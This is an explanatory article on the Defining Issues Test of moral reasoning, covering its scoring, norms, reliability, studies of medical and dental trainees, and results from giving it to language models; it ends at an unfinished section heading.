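# What Moral Reasoning Tests Such as the Defining Issues Test Show About Trainees and Language Models

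## What is the Defining Issues Test meant to measure?

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is a questionnaire about moral dilemmas that the American psychologist James Rest and his colleagues first published in 1974. Each dilemma comes with 12 considerations that might bear on it. Respondents rate the importance of each one and then rank the top four. The score reflects how far they favour principles over rules or personal interest. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, estimated that about half a million people had taken part in studies using the test. Medical and dental schools have given it to their students for decades, and since 2023 researchers have given it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

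One dilemma in the DIT-2, the 1999 revision of the test, concerns a famine in northern India. Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving. A rich man in the village is hoarding food while its price climbs, and Singh considers stealing so little from his warehouse that the man would probably never miss it. Respondents first mark how strongly they favour or disfavour the theft, but this moral choice does not count towards the test's main score.

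Respondents then rank a list of considerations. One might rank first the thought that a loving father would naturally steal for his family. Another might pick "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?" and a third "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" The published sample has no scoring key, but by Rest's definitions each of these fits a different schema, a general pattern of thought, built up from experience, through which a person interprets new situations. The first fits the personal interest schema, the second the maintaining norms schema and the third the postconventional schema, in which people appeal to principles or shareable ideals that they can use to judge laws and customs themselves. None of the three considerations settles whether Singh should steal, so respondents who disagree about that can rank the same one first and get the same credit for it.

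### From Kohlberg's interview to a questionnaire

The idea of grading people's reasons rather than their verdicts came from Lawrence Kohlberg, who began studying moral development as a graduate student in Chicago in the 1950s. His best-known dilemma is about Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can raise only half the price of the drug she needs. The druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg was more interested in a child's reasons than in whether the child said yes or no to the theft, so the interviewer kept asking why.

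Kohlberg used such answers to build a sequence of six stages, grouped into three levels. The right-hand column shows where each stage fits in Rest's later scheme.

| Kohlberg's level | Stage | What makes an act right | Rest's schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preconventional | 1 | It avoids punishment | Not measured |
| Preconventional | 2 | It serves one's own interests, sometimes through exchange | Personal interest |
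| Conventional | 3 | It keeps good relationships and wins approval | Personal interest |
| Conventional | 4 | It upholds law, authority and social order | Maintaining norms |
| Postconventional | 5 | It respects rights and fair procedures, even against existing law | Postconventional |
| Postconventional | 6 | It follows universal principles of justice | Postconventional |

Kohlberg held that people move through these stages in order, skipping none, and that each stage handles moral conflict better than the one below it (a ranking that critics have called culturally biased). To determine a person's stage, his group used the Moral Judgment Interview, in which people explain their answers in their own words and coders assign stages to what they say. The coding was laborious. *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002) also reports that the interview finds little evidence of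 stage 5 and virtually none of stage 6. This result is awkward for Kohlberg's theory, which describes stage 6 as the highest stage.

Rest avoided the problem in his 1973 dissertation by giving people statements typical of each stage. He had them restate each statement, then rate and rank the statements by how convincing they were. He compared the results with the stage the same people reached unprompted in a Kohlberg-style interview. They could understand statements from above the stage they usually used in their own arguments, but only up to a limit, beyond which they had more and more trouble. They also tended to prefer the highest stage they could understand. Rest concluded that people first come to like a new kind of reason, later understand it firmly, and last of all learn to produce it unaided. The restating task tired participants, so he dropped it and developed the rating and ranking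 task into the DIT.

A whole class could take the new test at once, and a machine could score it. Its makers concede that it began as a "quick and dirty" substitute for the interview. They later defended it more fully, drawing on cognitive science. They argued that people can report what they decided but have poor access to how they decided it, much as a three-year-old speaks grammatically but cannot state any rules of grammar. Rest and colleagues add that people in interviews tend to echo the interviewer's theory. Kohlberg's participants talked like the philosopher John Rawls, and those of the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who criticised Kohlberg, talked like feminists. A test in which people only have to recognise a consideration may therefore pick up tacit knowledge, which is what people know and act on but cannot put into words.

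This explains why the two methods disagree about how common postconventional thinking is. It doesn't show that the DIT has the right answer, since recognizing a good consideration on a printed list is easier than coming up with it. Narvaez and Bock accept this, and describe the DIT as measuring the less skilled end of a person's range, where printed words help them, and the interview as measuring the more skilled end. So a high DIT score is weak evidence that someone could construct a principled argument alone. A low score doesn't prove that someone failed to understand the postconventional considerations. Narvaez and Bock mention a 1987 study of fundamentalist seminarians who recognized these considerations but chose ones about norms that fit better with their religious beliefs.

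Because the test relies on recognition, respondents may also pick whatever sounds impressive. Partly for this reason, the considerations are short fragments, often questions, and respondents have to fill in the argument behind them. Some are included to catch people who choose by sound. The famine story, for example, includes a meaningless question about whether "the epitome of eating" is reconcilable with "the culpability of stealing". The Center for the Study of Ethical Development at the University of Alabama, which distributes and scores the test, says in *About the DIT* that people who can't follow the real arguments also can't tell them from meaningless ones. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020) assigns only nine of the 12 famine considerations to a schema, with four in personal interest, two in maintaining norms and three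 in postconventional.

### Three schemas in place of six stages

By the end of the 1990s, Rest's group had stopped describing the test in terms of Kohlberg's stages. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) presents the three schemas as successive answers to the question of how people who are neither friends nor relatives can cooperate across a whole society.

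Someone using the personal interest schema treats that question as if only face-to-face relationships existed, and works out what each person in the story, including loved ones, stands to gain or lose. Someone using the maintaining norms schema recognizes that strangers need common rules that apply to everyone, and authorities to uphold them. If the law prescribes an act, they need no further justification. Postconventional thinkers also question the rules. They believe an obligation must rest on ideals that others could share, that bind all parties equally and that remain open to debate. Kohlberg modelled his highest stage on Rawls's theory of justice, but the new definition is looser. Utilitarians, social contract theorists and virtue ethicists all qualify as postconventional, while anyone who puts the source of morality beyond scrutiny does not.

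The schemas do not match Kohlberg's levels exactly. Kohlberg placed Stages 2 and 3 in different levels, but they formed a single cluster in DIT data. The schemas leave out Stage 1 because the test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, and Rest's group assumed that people who can read that well have moved past that stage.

Rest and colleagues made a larger change to Kohlberg's account of how moral reasoning develops. Kohlberg described a sequence of stages, with each person at one stage at a time. Rest and colleagues wrote instead of "shifting distributions", meaning that a person may use all three schemas in the same week and the mix changes over the years. The DIT therefore gives a score on a continuous scale instead of assigning people to stages. *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, by Choi, Han and colleagues, summarises the usual account, in which children rely mostly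 on personal interest, adolescents rely mostly on maintaining norms, and postconventional thinking develops on the way to adulthood. The DIT cannot confirm the part about childhood, since young children cannot take the test.

Rest and colleagues report that level of education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores in large mixed samples, which range from junior high school students to people with doctorates. These figures don't show how much of the variation comes from schooling itself and how much from differences in who stays in school. Gains over time are better evidence. A review of a dozen studies of liberal arts students, 755 in all, found that scores rose between the first and last years of college with an effect size of 0.80, which psychologists consider large. A ten-year study also found gains among people who never went to college. Given these findings, it seems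 odd when a group of students' scores don't change for years.

Statisticians have also checked whether the answers have the structure that the theory predicts. *Stages of moral judgment development* analysed 55,319 cases and found that the order of the stages in the data matched the theoretical order well. Choi and colleagues used the DIT-2 ratings of 39,409 American undergraduates to compare a model with only three schemas to one that added a general factor shared by all items. The second model fitted better, as one would expect if moral judgment develops along a continuum. I would not give this result much weight, because an extra factor gives a model more room to fit, and a general factor could also reflect a habit of rating every item high.

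Such analyses can show that postconventional thinking develops later or is more common among educated people, but not that it is better. Rest's group openly said it was ethically better. They inherited this philosophical commitment from Kohlberg and built it into the scale, with higher scores for more postconventional thinking.

### One component of four

In the four component model that Rest set out in 1983, acting morally takes sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. A person can fail at any of the four, so good judgment is not enough for good conduct. Suppose a student on a hospital ward hears a senior doctor falsely tell a patient that an operation carries no serious risk. Moral sensitivity is noticing that something is wrong and whom it affects. Moral judgment is working out what one ought to do about it. Motivation is caring more about doing that than about getting a good reference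 from the doctor, and character is the courage to speak up and to persist after being dismissed.

Rest designed the DIT to measure only moral judgment. The test supplies the dilemmas and the relevant considerations, so respondents don't have to notice a moral problem themselves, and they give up nothing by ranking the considerations. *Beyond cognitive measures*, a study of medical school admissions, accordingly describes what the test measures as "one central component of moral behavior".

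Even within moral judgment, the DIT covers a limited range. Rest and colleagues regard their approach as better suited to macromorality, which concerns the fairness of laws, institutions and social roles, than to micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with in person. The DIT deals with problems such as whether a newspaper should print a damaging story about a candidate, rather than how to break bad news to a frightened patient.

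### Two related tests

Besides Kohlberg's interview, two other instruments recur in research on trainees and language models. One is Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, earlier known as the Moral Judgment Test, which also supplies ready-made arguments for and against an action and has respondents rate each one. Its C-score measures how consistently they rate arguments by their moral quality, whichever side the arguments support. In a version based on the famine story, a respondent who opposes the theft would score low if they rated a weak argument against it highly and rejected a strong argument for it, even if they ranked principled considerations first on the DIT.

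An Intermediate Concepts Measure is closer to working life than the DIT. Thoma, Derryberry and Crowson place intermediate concepts, such as informed consent and confidentiality, between the general schemas of the DIT and the specific rules of a professional code. Respondents judge cases from one setting, and the scorer compares their answers with experts' answers, whereas the DIT refers to no profession and has no expert key of this kind. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Measures of Ethical Development* lists versions for dentists, army officers and adolescents. Scores on these measures correlate at least moderately with DIT scores, so the tests overlap but are not interchangeable.

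### The same questionnaire for people and models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further, with human feedback, to respond to written requests. Since the DIT is made of text and requires only ratings and rankings, a researcher can give a model a dilemma and its 12 considerations and score the output as if a student had filled in the form. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) did this with seven models in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, and Han (2023) gave ChatGPT a shortened version in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*.

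In either case, the score records which considerations a respondent picked from a list. Rest's group wanted to learn more from it than that. They assumed that the schemas people use on the test also guide their decisions outside it, an assumption the Center for the Study of Ethical Development still qualifies with the word "presumably". It is uncertain even for a medical student, and nobody had language models in mind when the test was written. This leaves open what a score shows about the respondent's values.

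## How is the test scored, and what is a normal score?

Every DIT-2 score comes from 85 answers, 17 for each of the five stories. For each story the respondent chooses an action or ticks "can't decide", rates the 12 considerations on a five-point scale from great importance to none, and ranks the top four. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development allows 30 to 45 minutes for the test. *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026) tested chatbots with three prompts per story, one for each step.

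### The P score

The older of the test's two main scores, the P score, uses only the rankings. A postconventional consideration earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Other considerations earn nothing. Each story therefore has 10 points to give, and the P score is the percentage of all the points that went to postconventional considerations:

P = 100 × (points for postconventional items) ÷ (10 × number of stories)

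Three considerations in the famine story fit the definition of postconventional: what values will be the basis for social cooperation, whether stealing would "bring about more total good", and whether laws are getting in the way of a basic claim that any member of society has. Suppose a respondent ranks social cooperation first, upholding the law second, total good third and the loving father fourth. The postconventional items earn 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, so the P score for this story is 60. The same calculation gives a maintaining norms score of 30 and a personal interest score of 10. If the respondent earns 3, 4, 0 and 5 postconventional points on the other four stories, the total is 18 out of 50 and the P score for the whole test is 36.

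The three schema scores usually add up to less than 100, because some considerations belong to no schema. The famine story seems to have three of these. One is whether Singh knows a good recipe for tree-bark soup, another is the nonsense item about the epitome of eating, and the third is the idea that private property exists so that the rich can exploit the poor. The third reads like what the test's makers call an anti-establishment item, which reflects the view of someone who understands the case for law and order but condemns the people in charge as hypocrites. Rest's group placed this attitude halfway between Kohlberg's Stages 4 and 5 and gave it no credit in the P score. A respondent who ranks the property item first can therefore get a P score of at most 60 for the story, even if the other three picks are all postconventional.

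These unscored items take a noticeable share of the points. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* (Hren, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) reports average schema scores for 207 second-year medical students in Zagreb. Those averages add up to about 92, so about 8 of every 100 points went to items outside the schemas.

### What random answers would score

Someone who ranks the considerations at random will score 25 on average if 3 of the 12 are postconventional. Each of the four ranks then has a 3 in 12 chance of going to a postconventional consideration, so the average result is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 3/12 = 2.5 points out of 10. With four postconventional considerations, the average is 10 × 4/12 = 3.33 points, a chance score of 33.3.

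Tanmay and colleagues give these figures and note that the Heinz, prisoner and newspaper dilemmas in the original test have only three postconventional items each. This also lowers the maximum score on those dilemmas. A respondent who ranks all three items at the top must still give the fourth rank to another item, and so can earn at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points, or a score of 90. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) gives 95 as the highest possible P score on the full six-dilemma test, which matches the average of three dilemmas with a maximum of 90 and three with a maximum of 100. Averaging the chance scores of the same two groups gives about 29 for the whole original test.

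Someone who reads every item carefully can still score at or below chance, so a score near chance doesn't imply ignorance as it would on an ordinary multiple-choice exam. For example, a person who believes that rules come first might rank the two law-related considerations of the famine story at the top, followed by two about Singh's motives and courage, and score 0. When Rest and colleagues tried out the DIT-2 in 1999, they also gave the original test to the same people. Ninth graders, aged 14 or 15, averaged 23.0 on the original, and new college students averaged 28.7, almost exactly the chance score. The researchers had already removed forms that looked random, so these averages reflect real preferences for other kinds of reasons.

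Random answers score about 29 on average, but on six dilemmas the standard deviation is about 9 points, so roughly two random forms in three would land between 20 and 38. Many ordinary students score in the same range, so distinguishing them from random answers requires looking at how the person or program filled in the form. Tanmay and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early language model that scored close to chance, often picked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content.

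### The N2 score

The P score uses none of the 60 ratings in the DIT-2, and Rest's group spent some 20 years looking for a way to use such ratings. The obvious method was to give each consideration a statistical weight based on how people respond to it. Jean Evens worked out dozens of such indexes from a pool of more than 58,000 tests. All of them did worse than the simple P score, which astonished her colleagues.

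A better idea came from Georg Lind, the author of the Moral Competence Test. He had noticed in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage arguments widens from high school to college. Rest and colleagues found a similar pattern when they went back to data from an ethics course for dental students. After the course the students gave more weight to postconventional considerations, and they also became readier to reject simplistic ones. The N2 score combines the two:

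N2 = ranking part + 3 × rating part, rescaled

rating part = (mean rating of postconventional items − mean rating of personal interest items) ÷ standard deviation of the person's ratings of those items

The ranking part of N2 differs from the P score only in how it treats missing answers. The rating part varies about a third as much from person to person, so the formula triples it to give the two parts equal influence. Rest and colleagues then rescaled the result so that N2 had the same mean and standard deviation as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

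Take two respondents who rank the considerations identically and average 4 postconventional points per story, which gives both a P score of 40. Both also give postconventional items a mean rating of 4.0, if 5 stands for great importance, and both have a standard deviation of 1.2. The only difference is that one gives personal interest items a mean of 3.4 and the other gives them 2.2. The rating part is (4.0 − 3.4) ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 for the more indulgent respondent and (4.0 − 2.2) ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 for the stricter one. Before rescaling, they get 4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 4 + 3 × 1.5 = 8.5. (The ranking part has to be in points per story here. If it were a percentage, the rating part would hardly affect the total.)

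The formula doesn't include ratings of maintaining norms items. A person can raise their N2 score by caring less about who gains and who loses, even if their view of the law becomes no more principled. N2 is not a percentage and can fall below zero. Salisbury University (2020) in Maryland reported N2 scores from −4.3 to 73.6 among 1,769 of its undergraduates.

When Rest and colleagues pooled the studies that had established the test, N2 had an overall effect size of 0.94, against 0.69 for P. N2 separated educational levels more sharply and detected more change after ethics teaching. It predicted helpful behaviour about equally well and attitudes to civil liberties slightly less well. These comparisons somewhat overstate N2's advantage, because its developers had tried dozens of formulas on the same studies and kept the one that best showed the trends they expected. N2 still did better in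 new data from 1999, correlating with education at 0.69 against 0.62 for P, although the researchers had changed the rules for discarding forms at the same time. For most purposes the choice matters little, because the two scores correlate at about 0.95. But N2 has largely replaced P as the main score reported, so a reader comparing two studies needs to check which score each one uses.

### Careless answers

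DIT-2 scorers run four checks to catch participants who didn't answer seriously, such as one who filled in the answer bubbles in the shape of a Christmas tree. If a form fails any check, they discard the whole form.

The check that catches most people compares ratings with rankings. If a respondent ranks an item first but has rated three others as more important, that adds 3 × 4 = 12 to an inconsistency score, and mismatches with the second, third and fourth ranks count 3, 2 and 1 each. People do change their minds halfway through a story, so the scorers tolerate a total of up to 200 on a scale that runs to 600. The other checks are simpler. A form fails if the respondent has

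- left out more than six ranks, or more than three ratings on each of two stories;
- given more than 10 ranking points to meaningless items;
- rated 11 of the 12 items the same on two or more stories.

Rest and colleagues set the cutoffs by trial and error rather than from theory. They made fake forms, some from tables of random numbers, and adjusted the limits until the checks caught the fakes and let most real forms through. In their trial, the old, stricter rules removed 23 per cent of 200 participants, and the new ones removed 4 per cent. Among ninth graders, the figures were 58 and 11 per cent. The old rules disproportionately removed the youngest participants, who also tend to score lowest. This may have raised some of the earlier averages, especially for schoolchildren.

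None of the four checks would detect a person who answers carefully but insincerely, because anyone who follows the arguments can easily avoid the meaningless items.

### Seven profile types

The scoring service also sorts each respondent into one of seven types. Someone who clearly prefers one schema has a "consolidated" profile, which is Type 1 for personal interest, Type 4 for maintaining norms and Type 7 for postconventional. Types 2, 3, 5 and 6 are "transitional" and cover people who distinguish less clearly between schemas. In Type 5, for instance, maintaining norms comes first and postconventional second.

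One sitting of the test cannot establish that a person is "transitional." Someone with a mixed profile may be moving from one schema to another, as described in the theory, or may hold mixed views for life. The types are also coarse. Han and Chua put all four of their chatbots in Type 7, although the average P scores ranged from 57.6 to 63.8.

### How precise is a score?

Hren and colleagues put the test's reliability at 0.70 to 0.80, where 1 would mean no random error. This range covers both internal consistency, which is how far a person's results on the different stories agree, and test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's scores on two occasions match. The Center gives a slightly higher range, from the upper 0.70s to the low 0.80s. In the 1999 trial, internal consistency was 0.76 for P on the original test and 0.81 for N2 on the DIT-2. Shortening the original test from six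 stories to three lowered the figure for P to about 0.64.

Reliability also drops when the people in a sample are alike, because there are fewer real differences for the test to detect. Salisbury University found a reliability of 0.66 for its students, all undergraduates, compared with 0.76 for P scores in the 1999 trial, which ran from ninth graders to graduate students. The typical error in one person's score was about 8 points in both groups. Statisticians estimate this error by multiplying the standard deviation by the square root of one minus the reliability, which is 14.0 × √0.344 for Salisbury and 17.2 × √0.24 for the 1999 trial.

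An error of 8 points is large for an individual. If someone takes the test twice without having changed, the two scores will typically differ by about 11 or 12 points. One study followed 263 college students from their first year to their last, and their average P score rose from 35.8 to 45.8. A 10-point rise in a single student's score could easily be random error, but most of that error cancels out across 263 students. The DIT is therefore much better suited to comparing groups than to judging individual applicants.

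### Which norms?

A P score of 45 is hard to interpret without knowing what other people score. The table shows the older norms, which Tanmay and colleagues took from a 1990 test manual, alongside averages from the 1999 trial.

| Group | Older norms, P | 1999 trial, P (original test) | 1999 trial, N2 (DIT-2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior high school (ninth grade in 1999) | about 20 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
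| Senior high school (new college students in 1999) | about 30 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College students (final year in 1999) | 40–46 | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53–63 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

In both sets, scores rise steeply with education, but the final-year students of 1999 scored well below the older college range, which was also the norm for adults in general. Those students all came from one university in the American South, while the graduate students came from the Midwest, so part of the 20-point difference between the two groups may not be due to education.

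*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) provides newer norms from a much larger sample, based on the DIT-2 records of 73,740 people, with an average age of 23, tested between 2011 and 2020. Scores still tend to rise with education, though not at every step, and women score higher than men on both P and N2 at every educational level. *Moral Reasoning and Final-Year Undergraduate Dentistry Students in Australia* (2025) cites a mean P of 36.1 and a mean N2 of 35.7 from these norms for people similar in age and education to its own students. On the older scale, a P of 36.1 falls between the high school and college levels.

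The lower scores in some newer norms are not enough to conclude that young adults now reason worse than their parents did. The older norms come from a different version of the test and, to the extent that the strict checks were applied, from samples that had lost many of their low scorers. Newer norms are also not always lower. Salisbury University compared its students' mean N2 of 30.0 with three successive sets of American norms. That mean matched the average for first-year students in the 2003 set but was below the first-year averages in the 2014 and 2016 sets.

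Whether a group scores above the norm can also depend on whether P or N2 is used. The 30 Australian dental students who completed the survey averaged 37.8 on P, which is close to the new norm given the small sample, but their N2 average of 42.1 was clearly above the norm. The study nevertheless describes their scores as less than optimal because Rest once suggested that a P above 50 was optimal, a threshold 14 points above the comparison group's average. The study also says that nobody has definitively established what an acceptable average would be.

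Labels such as "graduate level" have the same weakness, because their meaning depends on which graduate students are used for comparison. Tanmay and colleagues used this label for GPT-4, whose average P score of 55.68 falls in the older range of 53 to 63. The highest scorers in the early research were professionals in philosophy and political science, and Rest used them to set the top of the scale. The graduate group in the 1999 trial had 37 dental students, 13 seminarians and three doctoral students in moral philosophy. The Australian study cites more recent American research in which first-year dental students, most of whom already hold a degree in that country, had average P scores of 34 to 38. If those students set the standard, a score of 38 is graduate level and 55.68 is far above it. GPT-4's average also included four dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues had written, which had no human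 norms.

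## Do scores stall or fall during medical and dental training?

DIT scores usually rise during college, by about 0.8 standard deviations in the older reviews and by 10 points on the P score, or roughly 3 points a year, in the study of 263 students. If medical students score the same in their fourth year as in their first, they have missed a gain that other students usually make.

How much of the expected gain medical students have missed depends partly on where they study. In Zagreb the typical second-year medical student is 20, so medical school covers the years when other students' scores rise, and the college figure is a fair comparison. American medical students have usually finished a first degree before they start, so they have already made some of the expected gain, and it is harder to say how much more they should make. In the older norms, graduate students score more than 10 points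 above college students, but some of that gap may reflect whom graduate schools admit, so it does not predict how much any one student will gain.

To look for the gain, some researchers test the same students twice. Others test several year groups at about the same time and compare them. This is quicker, but a gap between first-years and final-years may have existed when the classes started. The studies also use three tests, the DIT, the Moral Judgment Interview and the Moral Competence Test, and a fall on one doesn't necessarily mean a fall on another.

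### Medical students tested twice

An early claim that medical school holds back moral reasoning comes from a study of 20 students. Self, Schrader and colleagues (1993), in *The moral development of medical students*, gave Kohlberg's interview to 42 per cent of one class at the beginning and end of a four-year course. The average rose by 18.5 points, on a scale where 100 points equal one stage, but the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers suggested that medical education had "somehow inhibited" the students' moral reasoning. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The margin of error extends equally far above and below 18.5, so the result is as consistent with a rise of 37 points as with no rise.

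Five years later, the same lead researcher reported quite different results. For *Clarifying the Relationship of Medical Education and Moral Development*, Self, Olivarez and Baldwin (1998) gave the DIT to 95 students at Texas A&M University three times. The students' average score was 47.7 when they arrived, 53.7 at the end of a required first-semester ethics course, and 56.5 at the end of the fourth year. Both increases were statistically significant, and the total gain of 8.8 points is nearly as large as the usual gain over the whole of college.

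This result counts against the claim that medical students' scores never rise. The researchers attributed most of the gain to the ethics course, and the timing fits, since two-thirds of the gain came in the first semester. The students gained only 2.8 points over the remaining three and a half years. That is slow compared with college students, but by then they had already reached the graduate-student range in the older norms, and there is no good estimate of how fast people at that level normally improve.

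The best-known report of a fall comes from Quebec, where students can enter medical school after two years of junior college. Researchers at the University of Sherbrooke invited all 92 students in an entering class to take a written French version of the Moral Judgment Interview, and again at the end of the third year, when their average age was 21. Fifty-four students gave usable answers both times. The stage that each student used most often hardly changed on average, from 3.46 to 3.48, but a weighted average of all the stages each student used fell from 348 to 330 (p = 0.028).

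These results are compatible because a student may rely mainly on stage 4 arguments in both years but make more appeals to self-interest or to the people around them the second time, which lowers the weighted average without changing the main stage. The drop is small, though, at less than a fifth of a stage. Under Kohlberg's scoring rules, a difference of half a stage or less does not count as a change in an individual. By that standard, 39 of the 54 students did not change, eight rose and seven fell. The seven lost an average of 112 points each, and the eight gained an average of 42. But the 39 students counted as unchanged also lost an average of 14 points each, and that fall was statistically significant too (p = 0.033), so the decline in weighted scores was not confined to the seven who dropped by more than half a stage.

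Murrell (2014), in *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*, lists the Sherbrooke study among those that found a decline, and adds that another researcher, Jang, considered its interpretation a misapplication of statistical inference. The fall in the Sherbrooke study and the rise in the 1993 pilot study are almost the same size, yet researchers have cited both as evidence that medical school is bad for moral reasoning.

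Hren and colleagues gave the DIT-2 to second-year students in Zagreb and retested them later. Among the 75 students retested after two years, the average P score went from 34.7 to 34.8. Among 61 students from the next class, retested after one year, it went from 35.2 to 37.6. The researchers found no significant change when they analysed both groups together.

At the usual college rate, the two-year group would have gained about 6 points, but it gained almost nothing. The one-year group would have gained about 3 points and gained 2.4. The analysis found no reliable difference between the two groups' gains, so these results don't establish that growth stops between the third year and the fourth, when teaching in Zagreb becomes wholly clinical.

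Even the two-year result doesn't rule out a small gain. The published confidence intervals imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of between 11 and 14 points. If scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.5, the true average change could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3, a range that excludes a normal college gain.

The choice of index may matter here too. Personal interest scores fell in both groups, from 26.3 to 24.3 over two years in one and from 26.6 to 23.0 over one year in the other, although these changes were not significant either. N2 also uses ratings of personal interest items, so it might have shown some progress where P showed none, but Hren and colleagues report only the three schema scores.

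The Zagreb researchers could match only about a third of the students they had first tested, which they attributed to organisational problems. The matched students' first scores were fairly typical. The 75 averaged 34.7, compared with 35.2 for their whole class, and the 61 averaged 35.2, compared with 33.7 for theirs. Nobody can check whether the missing students later changed in the same way.

### One year group against another

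In autumn 2004 the same team tested 707 Zagreb students from all six years of the course. Third-year students had higher postconventional scores than students in any other year. Personal interest scores were lower in the third and fourth years than in the first, second and sixth. Scores for maintaining norms did not differ by year. Hren and colleagues interpret the change after the third year as a regression in moral reasoning.

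A peak in one year group could just mean an unusually good class. The researchers could partly check for this because they had also tested the third-years of 2004 a year earlier. Those students averaged 33.7 as second-years, between the classes before and after them (35.2 and 32.3), so they do not seem to have started out exceptional. The three second-year classes did not differ significantly, but the largest difference was about 3 points, as big as some of the changes the study set out to detect.

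Postconventional scores fell only when measured from their third-year peak. Apart from that peak, the comparisons showed no difference between any two years, so sixth-years scored lower than third-years but not clearly lower than first-years. Over the full six years, scores again showed no growth.

The team also tested 298 young adults in vocational retraining who had never attended university. Their scores were unrelated to age, which suggests that postconventional thinking does not increase with age alone between 18 and 27. Retesting these people, or following law or engineering students over the same years, would have been a better comparison. The college benchmark comes mostly from American students, and without a local group nobody knows whether other students in Zagreb gained 3 points a year.

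Murrell ran a smaller comparison at the University of Tennessee, using the three-story version of the original DIT. She emailed 593 medical students during the last month of the academic year and got 165 usable forms. The average P score was 42.2, almost identical to the 42.3 she gives for college students and well below the 49.5 she gives for practising physicians. She found no significant difference between students in the four years of medical school.

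The title of her study refers to the "failure" of medical education, but her results are much less definite. The 30 students about to graduate averaged 45.1 and the other 135 averaged 41.5, a difference of 3.6 points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −3 to +11. That range includes a gain as large as the one at Texas A&M. The first- and second-years had also taken a new course with some ethics in it, which the third- and fourth-years had not. If the course helped the younger students, it would have hidden some of the older students' growth.

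One comparison appears to point the other way. Jean-Tron, Ávila-Montiel and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in moral reasoning among medical graduates, graduates with other degrees*, gave the three-story DIT to 88 doctors training in paediatrics in Mexico City, 82 graduates in other fields and 67 adults without a degree. The median P scores were 33.3, 26.6 and 20. The researchers present this as the first evidence that studying medicine influences moral reasoning, but they tested nobody before medical school, so the doctors may already have scored higher at 18. Only 29 per cent of the invited doctors took part, compared with 88 per cent of the other graduates, so the doctors who volunteered may have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

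The fully qualified Mexican doctors scored far below the first-semester students at Texas A&M, who averaged 47.7. Differences this large between countries, decades and versions of the test are much larger than any effect of a few years' training, so comparing a final-year average from one school with a first-year average from another reveals little about the effect of training.

### Lower scores on the Moral Competence Test

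Studies that use Lind's test report a decline more consistently. Lind followed medical students in Germany and also had figures for students in other fields. As Murrell summarises his results, the medical students' moral competence fell by about 1 per cent while that of the other students rose by about 5.4 per cent. This is a stronger design than those used in Sherbrooke or Zagreb because it compares medical students with other students over the same stretch of university. By these figures, the medical students' decline was very small, and most of the gap came from the other students' gains.

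The largest recent comparison found a much bigger difference. In 2022–23, 685 first- and fifth-year students at two Czech medical schools, in Prague and Olomouc, took the Moral Competence Test. After the researchers excluded 28 of them, the first-years had an average C-score of 29.4 out of 100 and the fifth-years 21.9. The gap was about half a standard deviation, and it remained when the researchers controlled for school, sex, religiosity and time spent on the test.

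The test has two dilemmas. In one, workers break into an office to find evidence that their employer is spying on them. In the other, a doctor gives a dying woman a fatal dose of painkillers at her request. Fifth-years scored lower on both. Firm professional opinions about assisted dying, acquired during training, might explain the lower score on the doctor's dilemma, but probably not the lower score on the workers' dilemma.

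These were different students, however, and nobody had tested the fifth-years when they arrived. A German study shows why that matters. In *Moral competency of students at a German medical school*, Nadolny, Bruns and colleagues (2024) tested first- and fifth-semester students in Halle and again a year later, and 288 students completed the questionnaire both times. The younger group's score fell from 34.7 to 33.4 and the older group's from 29.8 to 27.8.

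In Halle, seventh-semester students scored 6.9 points lower than first-semester students, a gap very close to the Czech one. But when the researchers followed each group for a year, one lost only 1.3 points and the other 2.0. The remaining 3.6 points separate the younger group in its third semester from the older group in its fifth. Students may have lost those points in the year that the study did not cover, or the older group may have started lower. If the older group started lower, about half of the apparent decline was a difference that already existed between the groups.

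The drops within each group are also small compared with the standard deviation of about 18 points. Nadolny and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had a convenience sample, and they warn that all the differences could be due to chance. The pandemic also forced them to switch from a paper questionnaire to an online one for the second round, which alone might shift an average by a point or two. The share of students in the test's top band, scores of 30 or more, fell from 51.5 to 50.2 per cent.

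A 2018 comparison at a private medical school in southeastern Brazil used an extended version of the test with a third dilemma, about a judge. The 58 new students averaged 15.7, the 36 in their fifth semester 11.8, and the 45 in their sixth and last year 11.0. The difference between the new students and the rest was statistically significant. Most of it had appeared by the fifth semester, so if this is a decline, it happened early in the course. In Zagreb, by contrast, scores were still rising into the third year. Students at every level did worst on the doctor's dilemma, but scores on it did not differ significantly by year. The clearest drop was on the judge's dilemma.

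These studies sometimes describe moral regression in general, but the C-score measures only how consistently people rate arguments, and it can fall while their rankings on the DIT stay the same. The Czech and Brazilian results therefore do not contradict the flat P scores from Zagreb, and they are not evidence that P scores fall.

### Do the high scorers lose ground?

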